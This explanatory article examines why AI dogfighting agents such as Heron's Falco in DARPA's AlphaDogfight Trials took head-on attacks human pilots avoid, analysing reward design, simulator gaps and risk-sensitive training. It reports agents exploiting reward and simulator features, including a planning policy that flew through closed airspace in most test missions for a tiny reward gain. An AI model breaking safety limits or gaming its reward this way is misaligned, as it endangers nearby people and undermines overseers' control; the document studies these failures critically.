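# Why AI combat pilots use tactics humans would not, and what that means for safety

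## How fighter pilots limit risk and how combat agents are trained

AI combat pilots are computer programs that fly fighter aircraft in combat. They take in the position and motion of the aircraft around them and issue stick and throttle commands. Many learn to fight by trial and error in simulators, and some have arrived at tactics that human pilots avoid or may not even practice. The best-known example comes from the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest held in August 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

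Falco is an agent (software that observes a fight and issues the flight commands) from a small company, Heron Systems. In simulated fights between two F-16s, it turned at once to point straight at its opponent, flew at it and fired. It held that course until the last possible moment and then veered away, sometimes within 100 feet (about two F-16 lengths) of a midair collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization that covered the contest. Falco flew this way against other AI agents and then beat an experienced F-16 instructor, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger", by five fights to none.

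### From merge to kill

A dogfight is air combat in which each side can see the other. In the simplest version, two fighters fly toward each other and pass at a point pilots call the merge, where neither has an advantage. Both then turn hard, because a fighter's gun points forward and each pilot wants to aim it from behind the other aircraft. Hard turns reduce speed, and a pilot who loses too much early may be unable to turn when it matters. Eventually one pilot usually gets far enough around to threaten the other from behind. The other is now the defender, which the U.S. Air Force's manual for practice fights, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), defines as an aircraft reacting to an attack from behind the line through its own wingtips. The attacker still has to close the distance without overshooting, which means flying past the defender and becoming the target. The attacker scores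 a kill by holding the gun on the defender for long enough.

Pilots have a name for the place an attacker wants to reach. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the "control zone" as a rough cone behind an aircraft's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. That makes it some 700 feet across at the nearer distance and 2,800 feet at the farther one. Once the attacker is inside it, nothing the defender does can take the advantage away. (Pope and colleagues built the Lockheed Martin agent that came second to Falco, and fighter pilots helped them turn this idea into numbers.)

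Attacking from the control zone is safer and gives the attacker more time to aim. The defender cannot fire backward, and because the two aircraft are moving in roughly the same direction, the attacker can stay in range and keep correcting the aim. A head-on attack has neither advantage. In the contest software, the gun worked between 500 and 3,000 feet, inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the nose. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so they cross that whole band in less than two seconds, with their guns pointed at each other. They cover the last 500 feet between them in less than four tenths of a second.

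### What holds a human pilot back

Two of the Air Force's rules for practice fights are directly relevant to Falco's attack. Fighters must stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and in basic student training. An attacker must also break off any gun attack from more than 135 degrees of aspect once the range is under 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle between the target's tail and the attacker, so 0 degrees is directly behind the target and 180 degrees is directly in front of it. The gun in the contest reaches only 3,000 feet, so a pilot who obeys this rule never gets to practice a head-on gun attack (pilots call it a high-aspect shot) at a range where it would work.

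The Air Force allows head-on passes, so the Center for Public Integrity slightly overstated the rule when it wrote that pilots normally may not face off directly. The Air Force's procedure is for each pilot to clear to the right, and for the one whose nose is higher to try to go above. At the closing speed in the example, 9,000 feet gives them just under seven seconds to do this.

Other rules limit maneuvering near the ground. Pilots may maneuver without restriction only above 5,000 feet. Below that height, a defender may turn through no more than 180 degrees before the fight stops, and the steepest permitted dive drops from 40 degrees at 4,000 feet to 30 degrees at 3,000. Pilots call the floor of a practice fight the hard deck, and going through it counts as a crash. The hard deck in the AlphaDogfight simulation was 1,000 feet, well below the 5,000 feet required for unrestricted maneuvering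 in a real exercise.

The Air Force treats predictability as a safety measure. Pilots must assume that an adversary has not seen them and may maneuver unpredictably. A defender who has lost sight of the attacker and lost track of the situation must maneuver predictably and report it by radio. Even with both radio and visual contact, a crewed aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet from a remotely piloted one, twice the ordinary minimum between fighters.

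Hard turns also strain the pilot's body. In a five-g turn, the pilot and everything else in the cockpit weigh five times as much as usual. Blood drains from the head, and a pilot who cannot keep enough of it there loses vision and then consciousness. Crews who wear G-suits, which squeeze the legs and abdomen to slow the draining, must do a warm-up exercise on any flight where they expect to exceed five g.

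Debris is another reason to keep away from a target. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range is liable to fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. Fear of dying probably discourages pilots from flying straight at another aircraft as much as any rule does.

Rules, habits and instincts like these make up a pilot's risk norms. The 500-foot separation, the 135-degree limit and the 5,000-foot floor apply only in peacetime. In real combat, the ground, debris and g-forces still endanger pilots, who presumably still feel fear.

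In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest, Banger argued that obeying the training rules builds habits that a pilot carries into a real fight. He said that he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something, or taking a high-aspect gunshot, and that the AI would exploit this. His more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 give the claim some weight, but it is one pilot's explanation of his own defeat. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, said that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the two limits during the simulated fights. Habit evidently did not keep Banger within the rules when nobody was enforcing them, though it may have made him slower or less willing to break them. He flew from a chair in a virtual-reality headset, with no g-forces and no danger, so habit was about the only one of his usual reasons for limiting risk that still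 applied.

### How an agent learns to fight

Falco learned its tactics by reinforcement learning. This is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to a higher numerical score become more likely. The score is the reward. The rule that comes out of the training, and that maps what the agent observes to what it does next, is the policy. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, write the goal as finding the policy π that maximizes

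E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

where sₜ is the state of the fight at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, R is the reward for that step and E is the average over all the ways the fight might go. In practice designers also shrink rewards that come later by a discount factor. Pope and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step for policies that issued 50 commands a second. A point that such a policy could earn one second later therefore counted for about 60 percent of a point now, and one five seconds later for about 8 percent.

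Under the contest's scoring rule, an agent that held its opponent inside the gun's cone at a distance of d feet did damage at a rate of (3,000 − d) / 2,500 per second. The rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet, and the gun did no damage at closer range. If two aircraft approach head-on at a steady speed and the agent's aim stays on target, an agent that turns away at 1,750 feet, halfway through the band, does a quarter of the damage it would have done by continuing to 500 feet. Early in training, the agent's commands are close to random and it mostly flies into the ground. In some fights, though, it happens to stay on target a little longer than before and scores higher, so the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make staying on target more likely. After enough fights, the agent does this consistently. The passes at 100 feet were probably a by-product. They earned no extra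 damage, but an aircraft that keeps its nose on the target down to 500 feet has only a fraction of a second left to turn away.

Rewarding only damage teaches an agent little at first, because an agent that cannot yet fly straight almost never gets its opponent into a two-degree cone. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a technique known as reward shaping, and their choice of rewards can change how the agent fights. Pope and colleagues trained several policies with different rewards, plus another that switched between them during a fight. They rewarded one policy for being behind the opponent's tail, and it learned to seek the control zone. For two others, the "shooters", they replaced that term with one that depended only on how directly the agent's nose pointed at the opponent. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. They also began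 their training fights from different positions, which may have contributed to the difference. Pope and colleagues attribute the head-on attacks to the missing position term, which seems plausible because the shooters earned no reward for being behind the opponent.

An agent also needs opponents. In self-play, these are earlier versions of itself or a league of related agents. The Lockheed team started with easy scripted opponents and, once their agent was winning more than half its fights, added earlier versions of it and imitations of rival teams' agents. The training software then picked the harder opponents more often, so that the agent did not waste time on those it always beat. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, in billions of simulated dogfights, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. In both cases the opponents were programs,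 so the training drew on human pilots' knowledge of fighting only where the designers had written it into a reward or a scripted opponent.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call an agent's flying unpredictable can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. A tactic is unfamiliar if human pilots don't use it. A move is unforecastable if an observer can't tell in advance what the agent will do next. A decision is opaque if nobody can tell why the agent made it.

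Falco's head-on attack was about as unfamiliar as a tactic can be, given that pilots may not rehearse it. It was also easy to forecast. Falco opened every fight by turning toward its opponent, and anyone who had watched a few rounds knew what was coming in the next. Banger had watched them. He prepared evasive maneuvers against exactly this attack, and they saved him from a quick defeat, but he still lost all five fights without firing a shot. His forecast was correct and it did not help him enough. (It was also a coarse forecast. Knowing that Falco will come straight in is a long way from knowing its next stick movement, and Falco issued about ten commands a second.)

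The Lockheed agent is a good example of the unforecastable kind. Its designers ran identical fights with an identical network on two types of graphics processor and got significantly different results, sometimes a win on one and a loss on the other. The network's outputs differed by around one part in a million, and Pope and colleagues suspected but had not confirmed that the two processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 commands a second, such differences add up quickly. An engineer with a perfect copy of the policy could therefore have predicted the wrong winner by running it on the wrong machine, even though the flying in such a fight need not be strange. To make the agent perform alike on both machines, the team cut the numbers going into and out of the network to a few decimal places during training.

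Opacity depends on the form of the policy. Gorton and colleagues compare several ways of building a simulated pilot. One uses explicit rules, such as performing a jink (a sudden evasive turn) if an enemy is close and in pursuit. Anyone can read that rule and see why the aircraft jinked. A neural network would produce the same jink from a large set of numerical weights, which leaves the rationale implicit. The Lockheed policies had 12,288 artificial neurons in their hidden layer. An observer may learn from experience to predict the network's jink perfectly without being able to say what in the situation triggers it. Conversely, a program that flips a coin to choose between left and right has no hidden reasons, but nobody can predict its next turn.

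The distinction matters because different people face different parts of the problem. An opponent who has trained only against humans is at a disadvantage because the tactic is unfamiliar, at least until he has seen it a few times. A wingman a few hundred feet away urgently needs to know the agent's next move, whatever the reason for it. A tester wants to know the reasons, because he has to decide whether the agent is safe in situations nobody has tried.

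### AI air combat in late 2026

The 2020 contest was entirely simulated, but AI agents have since flown real aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems and combat beyond visual range as the next step. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 with a pilot on board who can switch between human and AI control. The program's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said at the time that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of such agents in war.

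The US Air Force has ordered two types of collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fight alongside crewed fighters. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that both have fired air-to-air missiles in tests and that the service wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032. The missile tests are no evidence that a self-taught dogfighting agent like Falco picks the targets. An F-22 pilot who controlled one of the aircraft in flight gave it high-level directives, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

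## Theory: why a trained agent accepts risks a pilot refuses

Ben Bell, a senior machine learning engineer at Heron Systems, said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that if Falco estimated a 51 percent chance of a kill from a head-on attack on its way into a neutral merge, it was "going to take it". He also said that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to limiting its own risk. Attacking at those odds is the correct choice for an agent with that reward, but a pilot who took every such fight would soon be dead.

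### When an attack pays

Suppose that an agent approaching the merge can either attack or leave. An attack ends in a kill with probability p and otherwise in the agent's own loss. The designer sets the reward at +1 for a kill, −k for a loss and 0 for leaving. An attack then earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is better than leaving when

p / (1 − p) > k

The left side is the number of kills per loss over many such fights, so k is the lowest exchange rate the designer will accept. If k is 1, which is one way to read Bell's "equal" weight, the agent should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent. If k is 10, it should attack only when that chance is above 91 percent.

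Pilots have good reason to want a high k because they have to fly again the next day. A pilot who attacked at 51 percent odds every time would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving five fights. Even at 91 percent, the chance would be only 62 percent. In training, losing a simulated fight usually doesn't stop an agent from fighting again. The software records the score and starts the next fight with an undamaged aircraft.

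Bell's remark is informal, but other designers have printed their figures, and several put k at or close to 1. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), which analyzes training in a simulator of that name, a kill earns 200 points and a crash costs 200. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses +1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 to 2 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind, and take away 2 for the agent's own loss. That makes k between 1 and 2 and puts the threshold between 50 and 67 percent. (The first two also use smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which shift their thresholds somewhat.)

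I would not read such numbers as anyone's considered view of what an aircraft is worth.

Selmonaj and colleagues take away 5 points for flying off the edge of the map, which is more than an agent loses for being shot down twice. They set the penalty higher because flying off the map may happen less often, so it needs a larger penalty to influence the training.

The calculation also assumes that leaving is worth nothing, which is rarely true. An agent that usually wins long turning fights gives up a good chance of winning one when it gambles at the merge. If leaving is worth v on average, attacking pays only when p is greater than (k + v) / (1 + k). With k at 1 and v at 0.4, the threshold rises from 50 to 70 percent. The Lockheed Martin agent was in roughly this position. Pope and colleagues report that whenever it survived the first exchange of fire with Falco, it could generally gain and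 keep an advantage. In most of their fights it did not survive that exchange. Leaving is hard when the opponent is already approaching with its gun on target, because turning away does not stop it from firing.

### How the Lockheed Martin rewards shaped its tactics

The Lockheed team published its reward functions, so we can trace some of the agent's tactics to particular terms. When the aircraft was behind the opponent, the control-zone policy's position reward rose to +1 as the nose came onto the target. In front of the opponent, the reward was about −1 wherever the nose pointed, so the policy lost about a point at every step of a head-on approach.

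For the two shooter policies, the team replaced this term with

−(θ / 180)^(4/9)

where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. The term is zero whenever the nose is on target, whether the agent is behind the opponent or straight in front of it. The control-zone policy also lost up to 2 points for coming closer than about 800 feet, but only from behind, because the purpose was to prevent overshooting. The shooters had no such penalty at all.

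The contest's scoring rule shows what a head-on pass was worth. Two aircraft flying at about 500 knots each close at 1,700 feet per second. Suppose that the agent's aim is perfect and that an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1. The total damage is the damage rate added up over the time it takes to close from 3,000 feet to 500:

(1 / 1,700) × ∫ (3,000 − d) / 2,500 dd, from d = 500 to d = 3,000, = 1,250 / 1,700 ≈ 0.74

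The agent removes about three quarters of its opponent's health in a second and a half. A single perfect pass would be fatal to the opponent at any closing speed below 1,250 feet per second.

The last few hundred feet of the approach are the most valuable. Between 800 and 500 feet, the agent does 0.17 of damage in less than two tenths of a second, so breaking off at 800 feet reduces its total from 0.74 to 0.57. Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent seemed to break off early, apparently to get into a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept closing in. Their agent hit Falco 7 percent more often than Falco hit it, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage.

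The team suspects this is a side effect of training. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters more practice with the gun. This made any single pass much less decisive. The agent also had no information about its opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

Their equations suggest another cause. The reward for a hit drops to half its full size at 1,000 feet and to about 2 percent at 800 feet, although the contest's damage rate was close to its maximum there. The penalty for being hit stays close to its full size down to about 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, an agent trained on these rewards could still be penalized for being hit but could earn almost nothing for hitting its opponent, so it had a strong incentive to turn away.

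DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the contest software, and they trained their own agents on gradually harder tasks, which can make shaping unnecessary. In the Lockheed agent, shaping probably produced unintended caution. Shaping isn't needed to explain Falco's attack, because the contest's own scoring favored it.

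### Four causes of risky flying

An agent may fly in ways a pilot would refuse because its training gave little weight to survival. It may also do so because the simulator lacks a hazard that pilots face, because the agent is precise enough to make the move less dangerous, or because it is exploiting an error in the simulator. These causes need different remedies, and more than one of them probably contributed to Falco's attack.

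**The weight given to survival** is the easiest to change. In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for training air combat agents, survival is one of the reward terms, each of which has its own weight, and setting a weight to zero switches that term off. Bell said Heron could adjust Falco to give its own safety a higher priority, which might make pilots more comfortable with it. He added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

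**Missing hazards** are harder to notice because the training results don't reveal them. Pope and colleagues describe three ways for a contest fight to end: gun damage reduces an aircraft's health to zero, an aircraft drops below the hard deck, or five minutes run out. They mention no rule for collisions. Debris could not matter either, since the fight ended as soon as one aircraft had no health left. If that is a complete account of the rules, passing an opponent at 100 feet was as safe as passing at 1,000.

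The simulator did include the ground, which makes it a useful comparison. The Lockheed team's reward system penalized the agent by up to 4 points for flying low. The penalty began well above the hard deck of 1,000 feet and reached half its maximum at 1,300. In 300 evaluation fights against three opponents, the version that the team entered in the final never lost by hitting the deck. That agent had learned to avoid the hazard that its rewards penalized, but it still attacked head-on.

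Designers can penalize other hazards in the same way, but only those that somebody has thought of. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that loses reward for rotating too fast, changing its commands abruptly, or pitching its nose up so far that the wing might stall. These penalties are meant to keep the flight realistic and avoid damaging the airframe.

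Precision can make a move less risky for a machine than for a person. Bell attributed many of Falco's wins over the Lockheed agent to better aim. Both aircraft were nose-on and doing damage, and Falco gained whenever the other's nose was a degree off. Suppose that one agent always has its gun on target and the other only 80 percent of the time. When the first has done a full 1.0 of damage, the second has done 0.8. Equally accurate agents would have even odds in a head-on exchange, but here the more accurate one wins every time, with a fifth of its health left. Pope and colleagues' account of the final is consistent with this, since most fights ended with Falco alive but badly damaged. The 51 percent in Bell's remark is the minimum chance Falco would accept, and its real chances were often much better.

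But some of that precision came from the simulator. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing, and that pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift to predict its next move. The contest software supplied the opponent's exact position, attitude and rate of roll, without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest. An agent with real sensors would know less, so a head-on pass would be more dangerous for it.

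Good aim also does little to prevent a collision. At a closing speed of 1,700 feet per second, Falco can issue only about three commands in the last 500 feet. If both aircraft break toward the same side, neither can do much to avoid the other. Pilots prevent this by clearing to the right, but the published scoring rule gave agents no points for doing so.

**Simulator errors**, unlike missing hazards, give the agent a false advantage. The contest's gun may be an example. Unlike a real gun, it did no damage inside 500 feet, so an aircraft that got that close was safe from its opponent's gun for the rest of the pass. The software also didn't simulate bullets, and instead awarded damage whenever the angle and range were right. An agent could learn to depend on either simplification. There is no direct evidence that Falco did, but changing the gun model and seeing whether the tactic survives would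 test this.

### Should a cheap aircraft take more risks?

Accepting these risks is arguably not a fault. Collaborative combat aircraft have no pilot on board, and air forces want them to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that losing one in combat is acceptable. Gorton and colleagues note that uncrewed combat aircraft do not have to behave like humans. If an uncrewed jet costs a quarter as much as the fighter it attacks, and only money matters, then k is 0.25 and attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent, which would make Falco too cautious.

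The arithmetic is sound, and it justifies a lower k for an uncrewed aircraft than for an F-16 with a pilot on board. An agent that moves from one to the other should therefore have a different reward. But an attack can cause losses beyond the price of the aircraft.

A head-on pass also endangers whoever is nearby. Let q be the chance that an attack destroys a friendly crewed aircraft, for instance through a collision or debris, and let C be the cost of that. The attack then pays only when

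p − (1 − p)k − qC > 0

For the cheap jet with a 51 percent chance of a kill, the first two terms come to 0.39. If a crewed aircraft counts for 10, a 4 percent chance of destroying one is enough to make the attack a bad choice. The sum should also include people on the ground under the fight.

An agent can also endanger its wingmen by not being there to cover them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes early tests in which each agent earned reward for its own position or distance to an opponent. The agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, so the designers switched to a reward for the whole team. These tests were informal, not a controlled comparison. Selmonaj and colleagues subtract 2 points when a fighter destroys a friendly aircraft, but they omit this penalty from the reward for the "commander" policy,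 which decides which opponent each fighter should attack.

An aircraft that is shot down also can't carry out any other task. An air force that wins 51 percent of its fights loses nearly one aircraft for each one it shoots down. At that rate, the 500 aircraft that the US Air Force wants by 2032 would be gone after about 520 kills.

Self-preservation can help win a fight even when nobody values the aircraft for its own sake. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a simulated battle between two swarms of 40 identical aircraft, in which one side steered to avoid its opponents and the other did not. The side that avoided collisions spread out, flew around the other and ended up in a tail chase, in which it destroyed every opponent. This is one sample run of a simple model.

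Penalties for losses are hard to set correctly. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained policies to plan air strikes in a commercial war game. Their reward gives a weight of 0.35 to the fraction of crewed aircraft that survive and 0.08 to the loss of expendable decoys. In a force of six crewed aircraft, each one lost lowers the reward by 0.058. In three of the five scenarios, losing a single decoy lowers it by the full 0.08, more than losing a crewed aircraft, even though the weight on crewed aircraft is more than four times larger. None of the attack plans that the trained policies recommended used decoys, and these penalties may be part of the reason.

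### Training agents to be more careful

The simplest way to make an agent more careful is to raise k. Another way is to keep the same rewards but change what the training maximizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, so a gamble and a safe choice with the same average count as equally good. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of spacecraft, describes two alternatives. The mean-variance criterion subtracts a penalty from the average score for how widely the scores vary. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

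*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) illustrates the effect in a small grid world with a safe exit and a risky one. The risky exit is better on average, but the squares around it deduct 2 points half the time. With the same rewards, the best policy takes the risky exit when the objective is the average score and the safe exit when the objective is a strict enough CVaR.

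Neither study involves air combat, but the same criteria are easy to apply to the choice at the merge, with leaving again worth 0:

| Rewards and criterion | Attack pays above |
|---|---|
| Kill +1, loss −1, average score | 50% |
| Kill +1, loss −2, average score | 67% |
| Kill +1, loss −1, average score minus variance | 81% |
| Kill +1, loss −10, average score | 91% |
| Kill +1, loss −1, average of the worst tenth | 95% |

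With any of these, a large enough gain can still outweigh the danger. Some designers therefore set a limit instead, such as allowing the agent to break a safety rule in at most 5 percent of missions, and maximize the reward within that limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on these methods, which treat safety as "a design requirement rather than an optional penalty".

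Bagci and colleagues tested the difference on their air strikes. A mission broke the limits if it lost a crewed aircraft, if one returned with less than 15 percent of its fuel, or if one entered closed airspace. A policy trained on reward alone broke them in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions, or 44 percent. In 1,000 of these, the aircraft flew through closed airspace. The reward did not mention closed airspace, and the routes through it scored slightly better than the open routes the policy had found. In one scenario, staying out would have reduced a reward of roughly 0.7 by about 0.035. The policy broke the rule every time for this small gain, which is a measured example of the missing-hazard problem.

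The paper's method restricts the policy to plans that a separate model, trained on earlier missions, rates as safe enough. The restricted policy broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 test missions. Where its attacks were effective, it earned almost the same reward as the unrestricted policy, 0.690 against 0.692.

Under the restrictions, policies usually did not attack in two of the five scenarios, although the unrestricted policy had found plans there that were both safe and effective. Before it found those plans, the unrestricted policy broke a limit in roughly two of every three training missions in those scenarios. The restricted policy could not learn this way, because each violation stopped its experiments in that scenario for about 20 missions. It takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks the limits no more than 5 percent of the time.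 In one training run, the restricted policy attacked 58 times in 1,200 missions, broke a limit in 55 of those attacks, and ended up not attacking. The resulting policy had a perfect safety record in that scenario, but the record alone could not show whether a safe plan existed that the policy had failed to find.

How a designer words the limit also matters. Several other methods that Bagci and colleagues tested limit the average rate of violations across all scenarios. One policy trained this way broke the limits in 3.4 percent of its missions, within the 5 percent allowed, but all of its violations fell in a single scenario, where the rate was 17 percent.

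These policies made one decision per mission, whereas a dogfighting agent makes ten or more every second. A limit on collisions would have to hold through many moves against an opponent trying to disrupt it, which is a harder problem than the one Bagci and colleagues solved.

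## Simulated dogfights: what agents did against pilots and each other

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether anyone could teach a program to dogfight. It chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, and gave them about eleven months. APL supplied the simulator, which used an open-source flight model of the F-16, and a series of practice opponents. The simplest, according to DeMay and colleagues, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted agent stood in for a novice pilot, and an agent trained by self-play stood in for an expert.

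At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft. By the second, two months later, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers, the standard skills of close combat, according to Javorsek in Aviation Week's report.

The finals took three days in August 2020. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, from starting positions that favored one side or the other. The best four teams fought a knockout tournament on the third day, with every fight starting from a neutral position. Each fight was between two F-16s armed only with guns and lasted at most five minutes. The agents were frozen for the event and could not learn from their opponents, but Banger could, and he changed his tactics for the fifth fight.

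Before the finals, Falco had trained on at least 4 billion examples, which Aviation Week equates to 30 years of flying the F-16. Bell attributed much of Falco's success to the variety of its 102 training opponents, which meant that it could not rely on learning the habits of a single rival.

### The scores

DeMay and colleagues give the results of the knockout rounds and of Falco's match against Banger. Pope and colleagues report that their Lockheed Martin agent also fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and won every fight.

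| Match | Fights | Score | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI (semifinal) | 20 | 13–2 | 5 |
| Heron (Falco) v. Aurora (semifinal) | 20 | 17–2 | 1 |
| Heron (Falco) v. Lockheed Martin (final) | 20 | 16–4 | 0 |
| Heron (Falco) v. Banger | 5 | 5–0 | 0 |
| Lockheed Martin v. weapons-course graduate | 5 | 5–0 | 0 |

The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other agents. If that count covers all three days, Falco lost about 5 percent of its decided fights before the knockout rounds and 15 percent during them, when the opponents were stronger and no start favored it. In the final it lost one fight in five. That rate wins a tournament comfortably, but a pilot fighting at those odds would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving five fights.

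The 5–0 score against Banger is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two sides were equally good, the agent would still win 5–0 about once in 32 matches, and five straight wins are consistent with a pilot who would win up to 45 percent of such fights. The fights were also much alike, since the same pilot faced the same frozen agent each time. But luck is a poor explanation, because the Lockheed agent, which another team trained independently, also scored 5–0, and neither agent lost a fight to a pilot.

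### The head-on attack as Falco flew it

From a neutral start, Falco turned in at once, fired at ranges of 3,000 feet or less and broke away late, sometimes within about 100 feet of its opponent. Many fights lasted little longer than one such pass. DeMay and colleagues describe "quick kills at the merge" against Banger, whose tactics were close to standard for an F-16. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," Banger said during the match, according to The Next Web.

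The training rules leave almost no room for this attack. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 1,700 feet per second and one turns away at nine g, the hardest turn Banger made in the simulator. To pass 500 feet to the side of the other, it has to start turning about 3,000 feet out, where the gun begins to work. If both turn away from each other, they can wait until about 2,200 feet. By then a perfectly aimed gun has done only a tenth of the damage it could do in a full pass. An aircraft that holds its course until 500 feet can move only about 12 feet to the side before the two pass.

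Both aircraft routinely broke the training limits, as Javorsek said. But Banger never fired, which in this simulator means he never got Falco into his gun's cone, so he presumably broke the distance limit and not the limit on gun angles.

Experts at the time treated Falco's head-on shots as a known tactic that pilots avoid. Pilots have a name for the shot and a rule against practicing it. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose agent finished sixth, had learned from interviews with fighter pilots that the way to win is to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its account of the trials, GTRI (2020), calls Falco's head-on shots difficult to execute and not typically used by fighter pilots. Banger told Aviation Week that in combat against a single adversary he "would love to have" an autonomous system take the shot.

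Eric Squires, one of the leads on the Georgia Tech agent, said that all eight teams had produced something "very similar to what a human pilot would do". DeMay and colleagues found that most teams' agents could perform a range of basic fighter maneuvers by the finals. Training in this simulator did not inevitably make agents rely on head-on shots, although the two that relied on them most finished first and second.

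### What the simulator left out

"We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," Javorsek told Fortune (2020). The contest differed from a real dogfight in several ways, not all of which favored the agent.

APL tried to give Banger the same perfect information that Falco received. His headset displayed the opponent's distance, closing speed and aspect, with an enlarged outline of its aircraft. An icon pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and the picture flashed red when Banger was taking hits. No real cockpit offers all of this, but Banger still had to read the display, while Falco could use every number ten times a second.

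The headset handicapped the human pilot. GTRI points out that fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in their own environment. Nobody repeated the match in a real cockpit, so we don't know how different it would have been.

If anything, the absence of g-forces helped Banger. He flew simulated turns of up to nine g from a chair, with no strain on his neck and no risk of blacking out. In a real aircraft he would have had to endure those forces while twisting around to keep sight of his opponent. But he also lost the physical sensations that pilots use to judge how hard they are turning.

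The gun was a bigger simplification. Fortune likened it to a laser beam, and there was no trigger to pull. Bell admitted that this spared Heron a difficult training problem, because an agent seldom gets a chance to learn when to fire. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a target crossing in front of him, but hardly at all ahead of one coming straight at him. Replacing the beam with a real gun would therefore affect head-on shots less than shots from the side. It would still cause more head-on misses, each leaving the opponent alive and very close.

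Javorsek worried more broadly that the agents could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about", according to The Next Web's report. He said there were "certainly some peculiar behaviors" in the fights, and added that modeling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". The Lockheed agent also learned to shoot head-on, with a different reward and network, so the tactic is unlikely to be a quirk of Heron's training. But both teams used the same flight model and gun, and a flaw in either could have misled both teams.

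Pilots who commented on the contest mostly accepted both the result and its limits. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, told Coffee or Die that the contest was "a far cry" from flying real maneuvers in an F-16 but also "a giant leap" in that direction. A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, was impressed by the trials but thought many aviators would find it easy to scoff at their artificiality.

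### How much was aim and how much was risk?

Falco needed both good aim and a willingness to pass far inside 500 feet. Without the close passes, it would have had almost no time to shoot, and without good aim, it would have lost many of the exchanges it started. Nobody ran an experiment to separate the two factors, such as making Falco's nose slightly unsteady or penalizing it for near misses. Its matches against Banger and the Lockheed agent provide some conflicting evidence about which mattered more.

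Against Banger, aim seems to have mattered more. DeMay and colleagues attribute the result to Falco's "highly accurate weapons employment". At a range of 1,000 feet, an aircraft had to point its nose within about 17 feet of its opponent's center to do any damage. Bell said that issuing about ten commands a second, where many rivals seemed to issue 50, made Falco's flying smoother but required it to predict its own path about three seconds ahead. Banger never got his gun on target, so Falco in effect took no risk of being shot, and it wasn't penalized for risking a collision.

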